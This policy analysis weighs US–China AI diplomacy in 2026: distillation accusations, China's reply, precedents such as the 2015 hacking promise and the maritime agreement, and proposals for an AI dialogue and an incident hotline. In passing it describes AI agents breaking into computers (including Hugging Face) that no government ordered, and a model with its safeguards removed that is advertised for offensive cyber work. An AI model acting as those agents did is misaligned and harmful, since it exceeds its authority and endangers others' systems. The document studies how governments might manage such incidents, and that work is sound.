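The advisory doesn't prove its accusations, and some of its dates conflict with when the models were released. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to the DeepSeek models, but a Chinese delegate could cite these dates to dismiss the advisory. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model.

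The agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and not a supplement to it, is also their weakest. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale only shows how much the companies wanted the data. Measuring how much the data contributed to their models would require comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it, which only the companies could do.

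Khalid is right that nobody had published evidence an outsider could check, but he treats the accusation as weaker than it was by mid-September. Just Security, a law and policy site, lists earlier reports from several sources, including Microsoft researchers who in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI. A negotiator could reasonably believe that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale and still doubt the specific claim about Fable 5.

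### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day that the American allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis", in Sinocism's translation. Its spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said American companies use it too, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies from competition.

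The ministry had taken a similar line in a statement on 27 July, after Kratsios's accusation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that companies in both countries commonly do it. The two positions are logically compatible, but together they suggest that Beijing objects mainly to the idea that distillation is wrong.

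The ministry has some support in the American industry on that question. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes distillation as common practice and reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "definitely a technical issue" when asked whether it was a technical or a policy problem. The American agencies also accept distillation as legitimate in research, but they object to fraudulent accounts, hidden locations and broken terms of use.

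The ministry didn't specifically deny any of those. Instead it objected to the terms themselves, saying that some American companies abuse their position by imposing broad geographic restrictions on users. Its charge of double standards is also weakened by a difference in permission. Chinese developers publish their open-weight models for others to use, so an American company that distils one normally has permission, while Anthropic has refused permission to Chinese-controlled companies. Beijing can argue that the refusal is unfair, but that is a dispute about market access.

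China's reply ended by offering "constructive and professional discussions" about AI and threatening countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. News outlets had warned since July that the dispute might derail the talks, including Pakistan Today in *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026). Yet Bessent and He Lifeng met twelve days after the advisory, and their governments agreed to continue talking about AI safety, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The public quarrel over distillation didn't stop the meeting, but the outcome doesn't show whether Khalid was right to warn against letting the quarrel dominate the meeting itself.

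### Putting distillation on the agenda

The case for raising distillation is stronger than Khalid allows. Proxies that hide a developer's location from Anthropic can also hide a hacker's, and the agencies complain that these proxies help users evade safeguards and make those users harder to trace. If vendors had to detect and report suspicious accounts, as Khalid proposes, they would find distillers along with spies. The problem he treats as shared therefore overlaps with the one he treats as a grievance. Distillation can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, which should concern anyone worried about terrorists using AI.

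Beijing has its own reason to examine the proxies. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back* that many Chinese researchers use them to reach American models and that the authorities have implicitly tolerated this. More recently, the authorities told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models because they feared American surveillance. Both governments thus had some interest in keeping Chinese users off Claude, although Beijing might not want to enforce this against the laboratories that benefit most.

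Raising distillation as an accusation of theft would be much less useful. The Chinese delegation would deny it, and the Americans could prove it only by revealing how they knew. Kimmel writes that past efforts at AI dialogue "devolved into energetic airings of grievances", and an accusation would lead both sides to repeat prepared complaints again.

The United States can also do much about distillation without China's agreement. In an April memo, Kratsios promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The September advisory recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns of use and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Lawfare doubted that the April plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and the volume of Alibaba's alleged requests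 in the following months suggests that it didn't. Better detection would still raise distillers' costs, unlike a complaint at the talks.

### Leaving it to the economic talks

Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic talks that already cover them, and negotiators could move distillation there too. Trade officials are used to arguing about intellectual property, and they can bargain with tariffs and market access. China's Ministry of Commerce has already taken charge of the reply. Biologists and software engineers could then focus on the subjects they know.

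Bessent and He Lifeng handled both sets of talks in September, so a separate channel would have been little more than a separate item on their agenda. The channels would be separate only if different officials under the two men worked on each, and if a dispute in one didn't give either government a reason to cancel talks in the other.

Some Americans would also see sending distillation to the trade negotiators as a concession. Beijing describes distillation as a commercial matter, while Washington chose to make its accusation through its intelligence and security agencies. Beijing could present the move as American agreement with its description. This seems a tolerable drawback, since the United States could keep treating distillation as a security problem at home.

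### Refusing to trade chips for safety

The governments have to decide whether to link the dispute to safety, whichever forum handles it. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, says the United States should reject any deal that eases its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Thorbecke writes that tariff truces and chip access "shouldn't be bartered" for promises about AI risks. At Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks.

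Such a bargain would be lopsided because the United States couldn't take back the chips it delivered and would have no reliable way to check whether a Chinese laboratory had tested a model as carefully as promised. The chips would also give that laboratory more computing power, so if it broke its promise, the United States could face a more capable model with no better safeguards.

The H200 episode gives a further reason. If Beijing prefers its own industry to American chips, as Khalid reads the episode, offering chips won't win many safety concessions. If Khalid is wrong and China still badly needs the chips, offering them might win more, but American supporters of the controls would be even less willing to sell. Beijing might have accepted a more advanced Nvidia chip than the H200, or one sold without the 25 percent charge, but Congress would find those offers harder to accept.

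The main argument for raising chip controls is that China wants relief from them and may lose interest in talks that exclude the subject. This would be a serious problem if China were discussing safety only as a favour to the Americans. But if Chinese leaders worry about pathogens and runaway agents for their own reasons, they can discuss them without getting relief in return, and their willingness to do so would be some evidence of how worried they are. The United States should not make safety discussions conditional on concessions either, for example by refusing to discuss dangerous incidents until Moonshot stops using Claude.

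MacCarthy describes a link that avoids some of these problems. Independent auditors would test all models, American and foreign, for risks such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it passed, so Chinese developers would gain access to American users by making safer models. Washington could do this under its own laws, without a deal with Beijing. But Beijing would probably see the tests as a trade barrier unless it had a say in them, and a platform in another country could still host a model that failed.

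### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The US and Chinese governments tried something very close to an agreement on conduct in September 2015, although Khalid writes that this approach "has never been tried". President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and they set up a regular dialogue between ministers with a hotline for requests that ran into trouble. Obama had the threat of sanctions to support his negotiating position. He had signed an order in April that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and newspapers had reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies.

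Opinions about the results differed almost immediately. Three weeks later Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies, beginning the day after the announcement. (Just Security reports that he is also among those who now attribute part of Chinese AI's rapid progress to distillation.) In June 2016 another security company, FireEye, found a steep fall in break-ins by suspected Chinese groups, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and FireEye partly credited Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said China had broken its promise.

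The promise allowed both governments to spy for national security, since neither was going to stop. A violation therefore depended on why someone had stolen a file. If Chinese hackers copied the design of an American jet engine, it could help an air force understand its rival or help a Chinese manufacturer build airliners. Investigators might trace the break-in to a particular office in China, but to prove the commercial purpose they would have to follow the file from a spy agency into a company, and then reveal how they had done so. China could answer that it had been collecting military intelligence, or that private criminals had acted without the government's knowledge, and no court or inspector could settle the dispute.

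Renewing the promise would do little about distillation. The hackers of 2015 broke into computers, while a company that distils a model asks it questions, often through accounts the company has paid for. Such distillation breaks the vendor's terms, but the promise would apply only if the two governments agreed that it was "theft". The Americans would also have to show that Beijing had knowingly supported it, and their own agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

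### Whether Khalid's rules would fare better

Even Khalid's idea of protecting civilian infrastructure has a precedent from 2015. That July, a United Nations group with American and Chinese members agreed that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, and Obama and Xi welcomed its report in September. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. The hackers hadn't caused the damage that the rule forbids, so the accusation again depended on what they intended to do.

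A list of forbidden targets would improve on the old rule only if it banned any entry into the listed systems. An accuser would then need to show who broke in and what they broke into, but not why. Both governments would have to give up spying on those systems, so a short list is more realistic than a long one. They might accept a ban that covers hospitals and water treatment plants. Agreeing to include power grids would be much harder because grids also supply military bases.

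The table compares the 2015 promise with the rules Khalid proposes. The last two columns are inferences from the wording of both and from what happened after 2015.

| Rule | What an accuser would have to show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 promise on commercial theft | Who stole the data, that the government took part or knew, and that it meant to help a company | The spying served national security |
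| No damage to listed infrastructure | Who did it, and that they caused the damage deliberately | The intruders were only looking, or the damage was accidental |
| No entry to listed infrastructure | Who broke in, and that the system was on the list | Criminals did it |
| Agreed response to a runaway AI system | That the other government knew of the event and didn't do what it had promised | It learned of the event too late |
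| Vendors must detect, log and report misuse | That a country hasn't passed the rule or doesn't enforce it | Enforcement takes time |

The rule for runaway systems has the best chance among the rules on how the two states treat each other. It requires a government to act after an event, such as by warning the other side or ordering a company to shut a system down, and the other government can see whether it did. Neither has to admit guilt, and the rule requires little of them in advance. Even R Street, which opposes any enforceable limits on American AI, supports channels for managing crises.

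However, Khalid's wording would bring back the old difficulty. He wants a rule for systems that do something "neither government ordered", but a government can't see whether its rival gave an order. A government could blame a deliberate attack on a malfunctioning agent and claim the gentler treatment meant for accidents, and its rival might not believe it when an accident was real. The rule would work better if it applied whenever an AI system running in one country broke into computers in the other, whether or not anyone had ordered it. The government of the country where the system was running would have to help stop it and preserve the logs, and the two sides could argue about intent afterwards.

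## Setting up a permanent dialogue and staffing it

A rule like Khalid's for runaway AI systems needs officials in each country who know their counterparts and will still be in touch with them a year later. One meeting in September could not provide that, so two of the proposals are for a permanent dialogue, a body in which named officials meet on a fixed schedule. Bishop called his the Strategic AI Dialogue, and Godek and Elmgren of IAPS called theirs the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue.

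### Bishop's low expectations

In the free parts of Sinocism that month, Bishop wrote mostly about whether the two governments were ready to talk at all, and he was pessimistic.

On 9 September Bishop said he expected little from the talks around Xi's visit, because of the quarrel over distillation and because the American side was "far from having any sort of coherent approach to regulation" and lacked staff with the power to work one out. He added that this incoherence helps Beijing persuade other countries that it is the more responsible of the two.

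A day earlier, Bishop had quoted Bessent, the man chosen to lead the safety talks, telling an audience that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". With that view, he could still negotiate sincerely about terrorists and pathogens, but he would find it hard to accept any safety measure that might lose the United States its lead in AI. His Chinese counterparts could also read the remark.

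Bishop also doubted that an agreement would slow Chinese AI. In Sinocism he suggested that tougher action against distillation, chip smuggling and remote access to AI chips might work better than "some unenforceable agreement based on trust". His view is compatible with a permanent dialogue, since governments can talk regularly without signing anything. But each crackdown would give Beijing a reason to cancel the next meeting, so doing both would work only if the dialogue is hard to break off.

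In the same issue, Bishop made a more practical proposal, that Anthropic offer its findings about three Chinese AI companies to China's Ministry of Public Security through the FBI's existing channel. Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations with their own users into Claude, including the names and email addresses of hundreds of people. Bishop thought this clearly broke Chinese law. Beijing probably wouldn't prosecute its leading AI companies on the word of an American rival, but the channel was working. In August, Chinese police had arrested 21 people in a drug case, acting partly on an American tip. Officials who already cooperate on crime could take on some AI cases without waiting for a new institution.

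### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue with four functions. The two governments would develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents, and routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their own rules. They would also agree on how to notify each other of an incident, and consult afterwards about what happened.

The governments would build the dialogue in phases, with a coordinating group overseeing several subgroups. Each side would appoint representatives to lead it, as they did for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a yearly meeting of senior officials under President Obama. The subgroups would cover military and civilian matters and include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. Naval officers, for example, would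 deal with an autonomous drone that flew too close to a warship, while a cyber subgroup would handle an AI agent that had broken into a shipyard's computers.

Shared definitions come first on the list, and delegates could start from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The framework grades risks and covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a think-tank analysis from June 2026, describes it as the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

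Under an executive order of June 2026, US national security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models", because a public threshold might reveal what the government knows about cyberattacks. American delegates would therefore have to negotiate a shared definition of a frontier model while keeping their own government's definition secret. They could avoid this problem by defining incidents first, since describing a break-in doesn't require disclosing a benchmark.

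Incidents can cause disputes of their own, though. Bishop (2026), in *PRC explanation of why there was no G20 communiqué*, points out that the Communist Party will count any AI that could threaten political stability as a loss of control. He asks what would happen if someone removed the safeguards from a Chinese model and used it to try to hack the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. A company called Abliteration AI has already removed the safeguards from one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and at the start of September it advertised the modified version for offensive cyber work.

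A Chinese delegate might report an attack on the Great Firewall as an AI incident and ask for help tracing it. The United States would probably refuse, because it has paid for tools that help people get around the firewall. The dialogue could survive a refusal if reporting an incident entitled a government to a hearing but not to assistance. The two governments would be wise to agree on this rule before the first such report, because otherwise a refusal would look like bad faith.

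Routine information sharing seems the easiest function to start with, but it depends on each government having something it is willing to share. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, holds most of the US government's knowledge about testing frontier models. In June, according to press reports cited by Asia Society, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the executive order took effect. An American delegation that couldn't publish such results at home would have had little to share with the Chinese.

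### The maritime agreement

Godek and Elmgren's main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the American and Chinese defence ministers signed in January 1998. In October 1994, aircraft from the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* had tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and China had sent fighters in response. The agreement provides for annual meetings, working groups on particular problems, and special meetings when both sides want them, but it doesn't limit what either navy may do.

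The agreement's first serious test came in April 2001, when an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days. The agreement was meant for this kind of accident, but ambassadors and foreign ministries negotiated the crew's release. The special meeting under the agreement took place in September, five months after the collision. The agreement was therefore used to review the incident afterwards, the fourth function that Godek and Elmgren list, but not to manage the emergency.

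Its later record is uneven. In December 2020, Chinese officers didn't show up for a scheduled online meeting. The Americans said this showed that China didn't honour its agreements, and the Chinese navy said the Americans had tried to impose their agenda. In August 2022, China cancelled the meetings. Officers met again in Honolulu in April 2024, then in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November.

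Godek and Elmgren conclude from precedent that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The maritime talks were regular and narrow, but China still walked out twice in two years, so whether both sides see value in the dialogue seems to matter most. The maritime agreement also shows that a dialogue can stop for a long time and restart without anyone renegotiating it.

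Officials can also promise less about AI systems than about warships. The naval officers at the maritime talks come from a navy that can order its captains to keep their distance, but no American official ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A dialogue on AI incidents needs companies to supply the facts and carry out the remedies, which is presumably why Godek and Elmgren want industry in the subgroups. However, a company would have good reason to say little about its own failures in front of competitors and governments.

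### What the 2022 suspensions spared

Kimmel lists political crises first among the reasons American talks with China fail. Besides the EP-3 collision, he cites NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. Two days after Pelosi left, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military meetings and suspended talks or cooperation in five other fields. None of the eight was related to her visit. The main difficulty for a permanent AI dialogue is that a dispute over Taiwan could end it too, even if its members did everything right.

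The consequences varied a great deal from one channel to another.

| Channel | What Beijing did in August 2022 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended them | Biden and Xi agreed to resume contact in November 2022 |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | Suspended it | Biden and Xi agreed to resume it in November 2023, and a working group met in January 2024 |
| Maritime safety talks | Cancelled the meetings | Officers met again in April 2024 |
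| Economic talks | Left them alone | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met Vice Premier Liu He in January 2023 |
| Unofficial talks on AI and security between Brookings and Tsinghua | Left them alone | They continued |

Beijing seems to have chosen subjects on which the Americans wanted something. It kept the economic talks, in which it had a large stake. If it reasoned the same way in another crisis, an AI dialogue would be more at risk the more Beijing saw it as a favour to Washington. American warnings that help Chinese banks fend off AI-driven attacks would protect the dialogue better than any clause making it permanent, because China would lose those warnings if it walked out.

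A prominent dialogue is more tempting to suspend, because cancelling a meeting between a vice premier and a Treasury secretary draws far more attention than cancelling a call between software testers. But Kimmel also argues that officials need visible support from their presidents before they can engage in practical work, and he is probably right that few would take the risk otherwise. The governments could get some of the benefits of both prominence and discretion by having their presidents announce the dialogue, then letting the subgroups meet quietly on their own schedule. If subgroups needed the coordinating group's permission for every meeting, they would have to stop meeting whenever it did.

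A fixed date for the next meeting makes a cancellation visible and saves officials from negotiating each meeting afresh, but it gives a government no reason to attend. A date is also easy to set, and the governments did set one for the dialogue they announced later in September, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The maritime talks had an annual schedule too.

Unofficial talks are the best backup when official talks are suspended. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) features R. David Edelman, a former White House official who by July had spent seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, a period that included suspensions of official talks. Experts in these dialogues can keep discussing test methods when officials can't, and can brief the officials later. They can't make commitments on a government's behalf.

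A permanent dialogue must also survive elections. The maritime agreement has outlasted five changes of American president. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue ended with Obama's presidency, after eight annual rounds. It had grown so broad that its last meeting listed more than a hundred results on the strategic side alone. Trump replaced it in 2017 with new dialogues that soon lapsed. Godek and Elmgren borrow from both precedents, but would do better to take more from the maritime agreement, because it belongs to two defence ministries with a lasting interest in avoiding collisions and neither president needs to claim it as an achievement.

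Asia Society instead says the Geneva channel didn't survive the change of president mainly because the general diplomats and White House staff who ran it lacked technical capacity and authority over frontier models. That may have contributed, but expertise alone gives a dialogue little protection, since a new president who dislikes the subject can still end it. The climate talks had experienced envoys and specialists on both sides, but China suspended them in 2022, and they lapsed again after Trump returned to office.

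*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing, which would be less formal than an institution. The history suggests that the two countries have never managed anything much more permanent.

### Who knows and who decides

A good schedule would be of little use if the delegates couldn't answer for their governments. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" inside both governments. The agencies that know how to test a frontier model are mostly not the ones that can give orders. Xiao used the phrase for the same kind of gap between companies and governments.

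CAISI is the clearest American example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let it test their advanced models, but the arrangements are voluntary and CAISI can't block a release. Its politics are also unsettled. In April 2026, the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department then picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

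That episode narrows the pool of people who could staff a dialogue. Much of the world's experience in testing frontier models comes from a few companies. If having worked at one of them disqualifies a candidate, the government will have to send people who learned the subject second-hand.

China's closest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Several members test models, but the association doesn't. A CAISI official would therefore meet a Chinese scholar who speaks for a research institute, unless Beijing gave some of these institutes an official role. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to do so.

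In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put one of the institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it, so it would be an awkward partner. American officials, including those at CAISI, have also had little serious contact with China's safety researchers, even at international summits that both attended, so the two groups would have to get to know each other while negotiating.

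Power over AI is spread at least as widely in China. The Cyberspace Administration controls which chatbots may reach the public. The industry ministry handles technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, directs investment. Police, intelligence and military bodies each have a role. The Foreign Ministry can present China's principles abroad, but it lacks the rank to direct any of these agencies and relies on outside experts for technical advice.

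This explains why Asia Society thinks some of the most important Chinese officials may rarely deal directly with American delegates. One is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who oversees the party commission above the Cyberspace Administration. A Chinese negotiator might agree to share incident reports, only for the agency that has them to refuse. American delegates could test this early by asking for something small that requires a second agency's consent, such as a named contact at the Cyberspace Administration.

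### Treasury and the alternatives

Bessent has this role because Trump had given him authority to lead the trade negotiations that produced the AI dialogue, and because he is interested in the subject. The Treasury has never played a major part in AI policy. Asia Society expected that coordinating with every other agency that wanted to join would strain Bessent's small staff.

In September that staff lost Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer and Bessent's top AI adviser. Bishop reported, citing Politico, that Corcos had been moved away from AI policy after relaying "private misgivings over White House policy to AI companies". The timing was bad, about two weeks before Xi's arrival, but the reason for the move may do more lasting harm. Officials need to talk frankly with companies to get good information from them. A government is entitled to expect its advisers to keep internal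 disagreements private, but others at the Treasury may conclude that it is safer to talk to companies less.

The table compares the Treasury with other possible leaders. It draws mostly on Asia Society's account of the agencies.

| Possible American lead | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | The president's backing and regular contact with He Lifeng | Few staff and little AI expertise |
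| State Department's arms control bureau | Responsible for strategic stability and the risk of escalation | Arms control methods may not suit commercial products |
| CAISI | The most experience in testing frontier models | No power over companies and weak political standing |
| Energy Department | Has run classified tests of models for nuclear risks since April 2024 | Its expertise covers only some of the subjects |
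| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy across agencies | Frontier AI raises questions well beyond cyber defence |
| National Security Agency | Technical skill and great influence in Washington | An intelligence agency is a poor choice for opening talks |
| A White House AI coordinator | Could bring agencies and companies together | The post was vacant when Asia Society wrote |

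People who see frontier AI as a kind of weapon would probably choose the State Department to lead the dialogue, but its arms control negotiators are used to discussing weapons that governments own, not products that companies sell to millions of customers. The Energy Department is the most interesting alternative because its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting. Asia Society and Kimmel both think that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most workable early subject. If the governments start there, the Energy Department should take part even if another department leads.

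The strongest argument for the Treasury is that its channel to Beijing keeps working. A trade crisis tends to bring the trade negotiators together because settling it is their job. Fudan University's analysts describe the trade teams as a relatively frequent and stable means of communication, and the events of 2022 and October 2025 support that description. In October 2025, China tightened its controls on rare earths and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Bessent and He Lifeng met in Kuala Lumpur about two weeks later.

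The Fudan analysts also see the disadvantage that the AI dialogue will lean towards trade and export controls. AI safety would be the easiest item to drop from a crowded meeting because, unlike tariffs, it usually has no deadlines. Bessent's position also rests on one president's trust in him, and the next Treasury secretary may have neither the interest nor the mandate. Bessent kept the role for the time being. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he announced in November that the dialogue had begun.

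A sensible compromise would keep the Treasury as chair and give the permanent work to a deputy from an agency focused on AI, with the Energy Department or CAISI leading the technical subgroups. Brookings likewise recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts. The deputy would need authority to schedule meetings without the secretary. Otherwise the experts would have to wait until Bessent was free, and the dialogue would last only as long as he stayed interested.

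### Huang Ru or Zeng Yi

Bishop named Huang Ru of the NDRC as someone who "absolutely should be on the PRC side". Huang is a microelectronics scientist and a vice chair of the commission, and few people with her scientific training hold such an influential position in Beijing. According to Asia Society, she reportedly manages the AI work of a leading group on the semiconductor industry, which has its office at the NDRC.

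Reuters named two men as possible leaders of the Chinese delegation, Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng. Whichever of them led the talks, Huang could probably also reach the other, because Ding formally oversees the NDRC and He still has a network of officials inside it.

However, her appointment would risk bringing export controls into the talks, because she is responsible for China's supply of chips. Several American advisers want to keep that subject out. Asia Society also notes that the NDRC deals mainly with data centres and industrial policy, not the safety of frontier models. Bishop's choice makes more sense if the purpose is to reach someone who can get things done than if it is to compare safety tests.

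Asia Society is watching for a different delegate, Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Zeng knows the safety research and the foreigners who work on it, but has no authority over Chinese companies. If China sent only Zeng, the discussion might be excellent but have no effect in Beijing, while a delegation with only Huang might talk about computing power. Sending both would show that China meant to connect safety with computing power, and the Americans would need to send a similar pair.

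### Kimmel's call for public comment

Much of the expertise would remain outside government even with good appointments. Kimmel wants negotiators to ask for it openly. After the May summit, Washington invited public comments on the new US–China Board of Trade, including on tariff changes for goods that aren't sensitive. He suggests doing the same for AI safety and proposes three questions:

- Which safety efforts will succeed less well without the other country's government?
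- What early warning signs do the latest open-weight models show?
- Which best practices does industry support that both governments might endorse?

The first question is the most useful because it is about the benefit of cooperation, which Kimmel's own survey didn't measure. Companies and researchers could point to work that neither country can do alone, such as tracing an attack that passes through servers in both. The third question could produce a list of practices that companies already follow, which would be easy to endorse but change little.

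If negotiators invite public comment on the AI talks, they would also need a confidential route for the most valuable answers. A researcher who has found a way around a model's safeguards can't describe it in a public filing, and Chinese officials would learn from the public answers what American companies fear. Kimmel calls public comment an easy win, which it may be for tariffs, because an importer can say which duty hurts and by how much without telling Beijing anything it doesn't already know.

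China could run a similar exercise. The Cyberspace Administration invited comments on its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version in July was noticeably looser. The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, for instance, while the final rules asked them to take steps to improve it. Chinese companies and scholars evidently had some influence, at least on an issue where Beijing also wanted its industry to grow.

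Kimmel published his advice in the month of the summit, and comment periods normally last several weeks, so the answers could have helped only with later meetings. A permanent dialogue could use them and repeat the questions each year as the models change. Someone would have to read the answers and distinguish sound technical proposals from corporate lobbying. CAISI has staff who could do this, but the Treasury had just moved its best-placed adviser to other work.

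## Building a channel for AI incident alerts

Several of the September proposals include an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn the other of a serious event involving an AI system. Talks held a few times a year are too slow for an emergency. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to hear about it long before the next scheduled meeting.

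The first of the Center for American Progress's five recommendations was an "AI red phone" on which the two governments could share urgent safety concerns in real time. Godek and Elmgren's proposed dialogue would include notification procedures and joint reviews. On 20 September in New York, Bessent proposed to He Lifeng a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

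*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the alert system as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. China's official news agency, Xinhua, mentioned AI in its account of the meeting but not the proposal. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published shortly after the Geneva talks, recommended copying two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up a hotline because ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow; the Soviet ambassador in Washington had been sending his by telegraph messenger. In 1971 the governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and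 risk a war.

The 1963 agreement created a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the 1971 agreement set out when officials should use it. CAP's red phone is closer to the 1963 agreement, while Godek and Elmgren's procedures are closer to the 1971 one. Rules for when to use a hotline are much harder to write for AI.

### Noticing the event

After an accident with a nuclear weapon, the government that has to give the warning owns the weapon, whereas an AI incident will usually begin inside a company. The company has to notice the incident and tell its own government before any official can warn the other country, and it has lawyers, customers and investors to consider before it reports.

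Existing laws are of limited help. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the 15-day reports go to a state office, not to the federal government. China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour. Beijing could therefore learn within hours that something had attacked a Chinese power grid, before Washington heard that an American company's agent was responsible.

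In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of IAPS research written soon after the May summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries. Elmgren, who also worked on the institute's dialogue proposal, and Koh would start on the channel anyway, since it will take time to build and AI is advancing quickly. That is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the channel to detect incidents, because a government that cannot require its companies to report them can only promise to pass on what it happens to learn.

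The victim may also notice first, as Hugging Face did in July. The first message on the line could then be a question, such as whether the other government knows anything about an agent running from a particular data centre. Elmgren and Koh don't want the channel used for attribution, meaning establishing who is behind an attack. That is sensible, because accusations could quickly ruin the channel. But the officials on the line would need permission to ask whose system is involved without accusing anyone of sending it.

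### Deciding what to report

Bessent's threshold was an effect on national security. Elmgren and Koh's more specific threshold would cover a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is controlled by someone who has compromised or misused it, and which endangers life or property badly enough to need "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude gradual problems, such as a model slowly becoming less reliable, and attacks that are clearly the work of a state.

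The last exclusion would be hard to apply in the first hours. Suppose agents running on rented American servers attack a Chinese bank. They might belong to a careless laboratory, to criminals who paid with stolen credit cards, or to an intelligence service that wants to look like either. If American officials had to rule out state involvement before sending an alert, the alert might take weeks. A threshold based on what the system has visibly done would let them send it the same day.

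If the threshold is very low, officials will receive an alert about every misbehaving agent and stop reading them carefully. Each alert also risks embarrassing a company or disclosing something useful to a rival. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, addresses this by separating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response in a presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency. Information sharing covers matters such as newly found weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, while the other two deal with particular events. Elmgren and Koh borrow these distinctions and propose three tiers that set when the channel is used and how it works in each case. Minor incidents could then go into a routine exchange, leaving the urgent line for events that can't wait.

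### Who sends the warning and who receives it

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, with support from CAISI. The State Department already runs the American half of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with Moscow, and CAISI knows the frontier developers. An equivalent centre for AI could have a director from one agency and a deputy from the other. For the Chinese end, they suggest that the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration share the role, or that the Cyberspace Administration lead.

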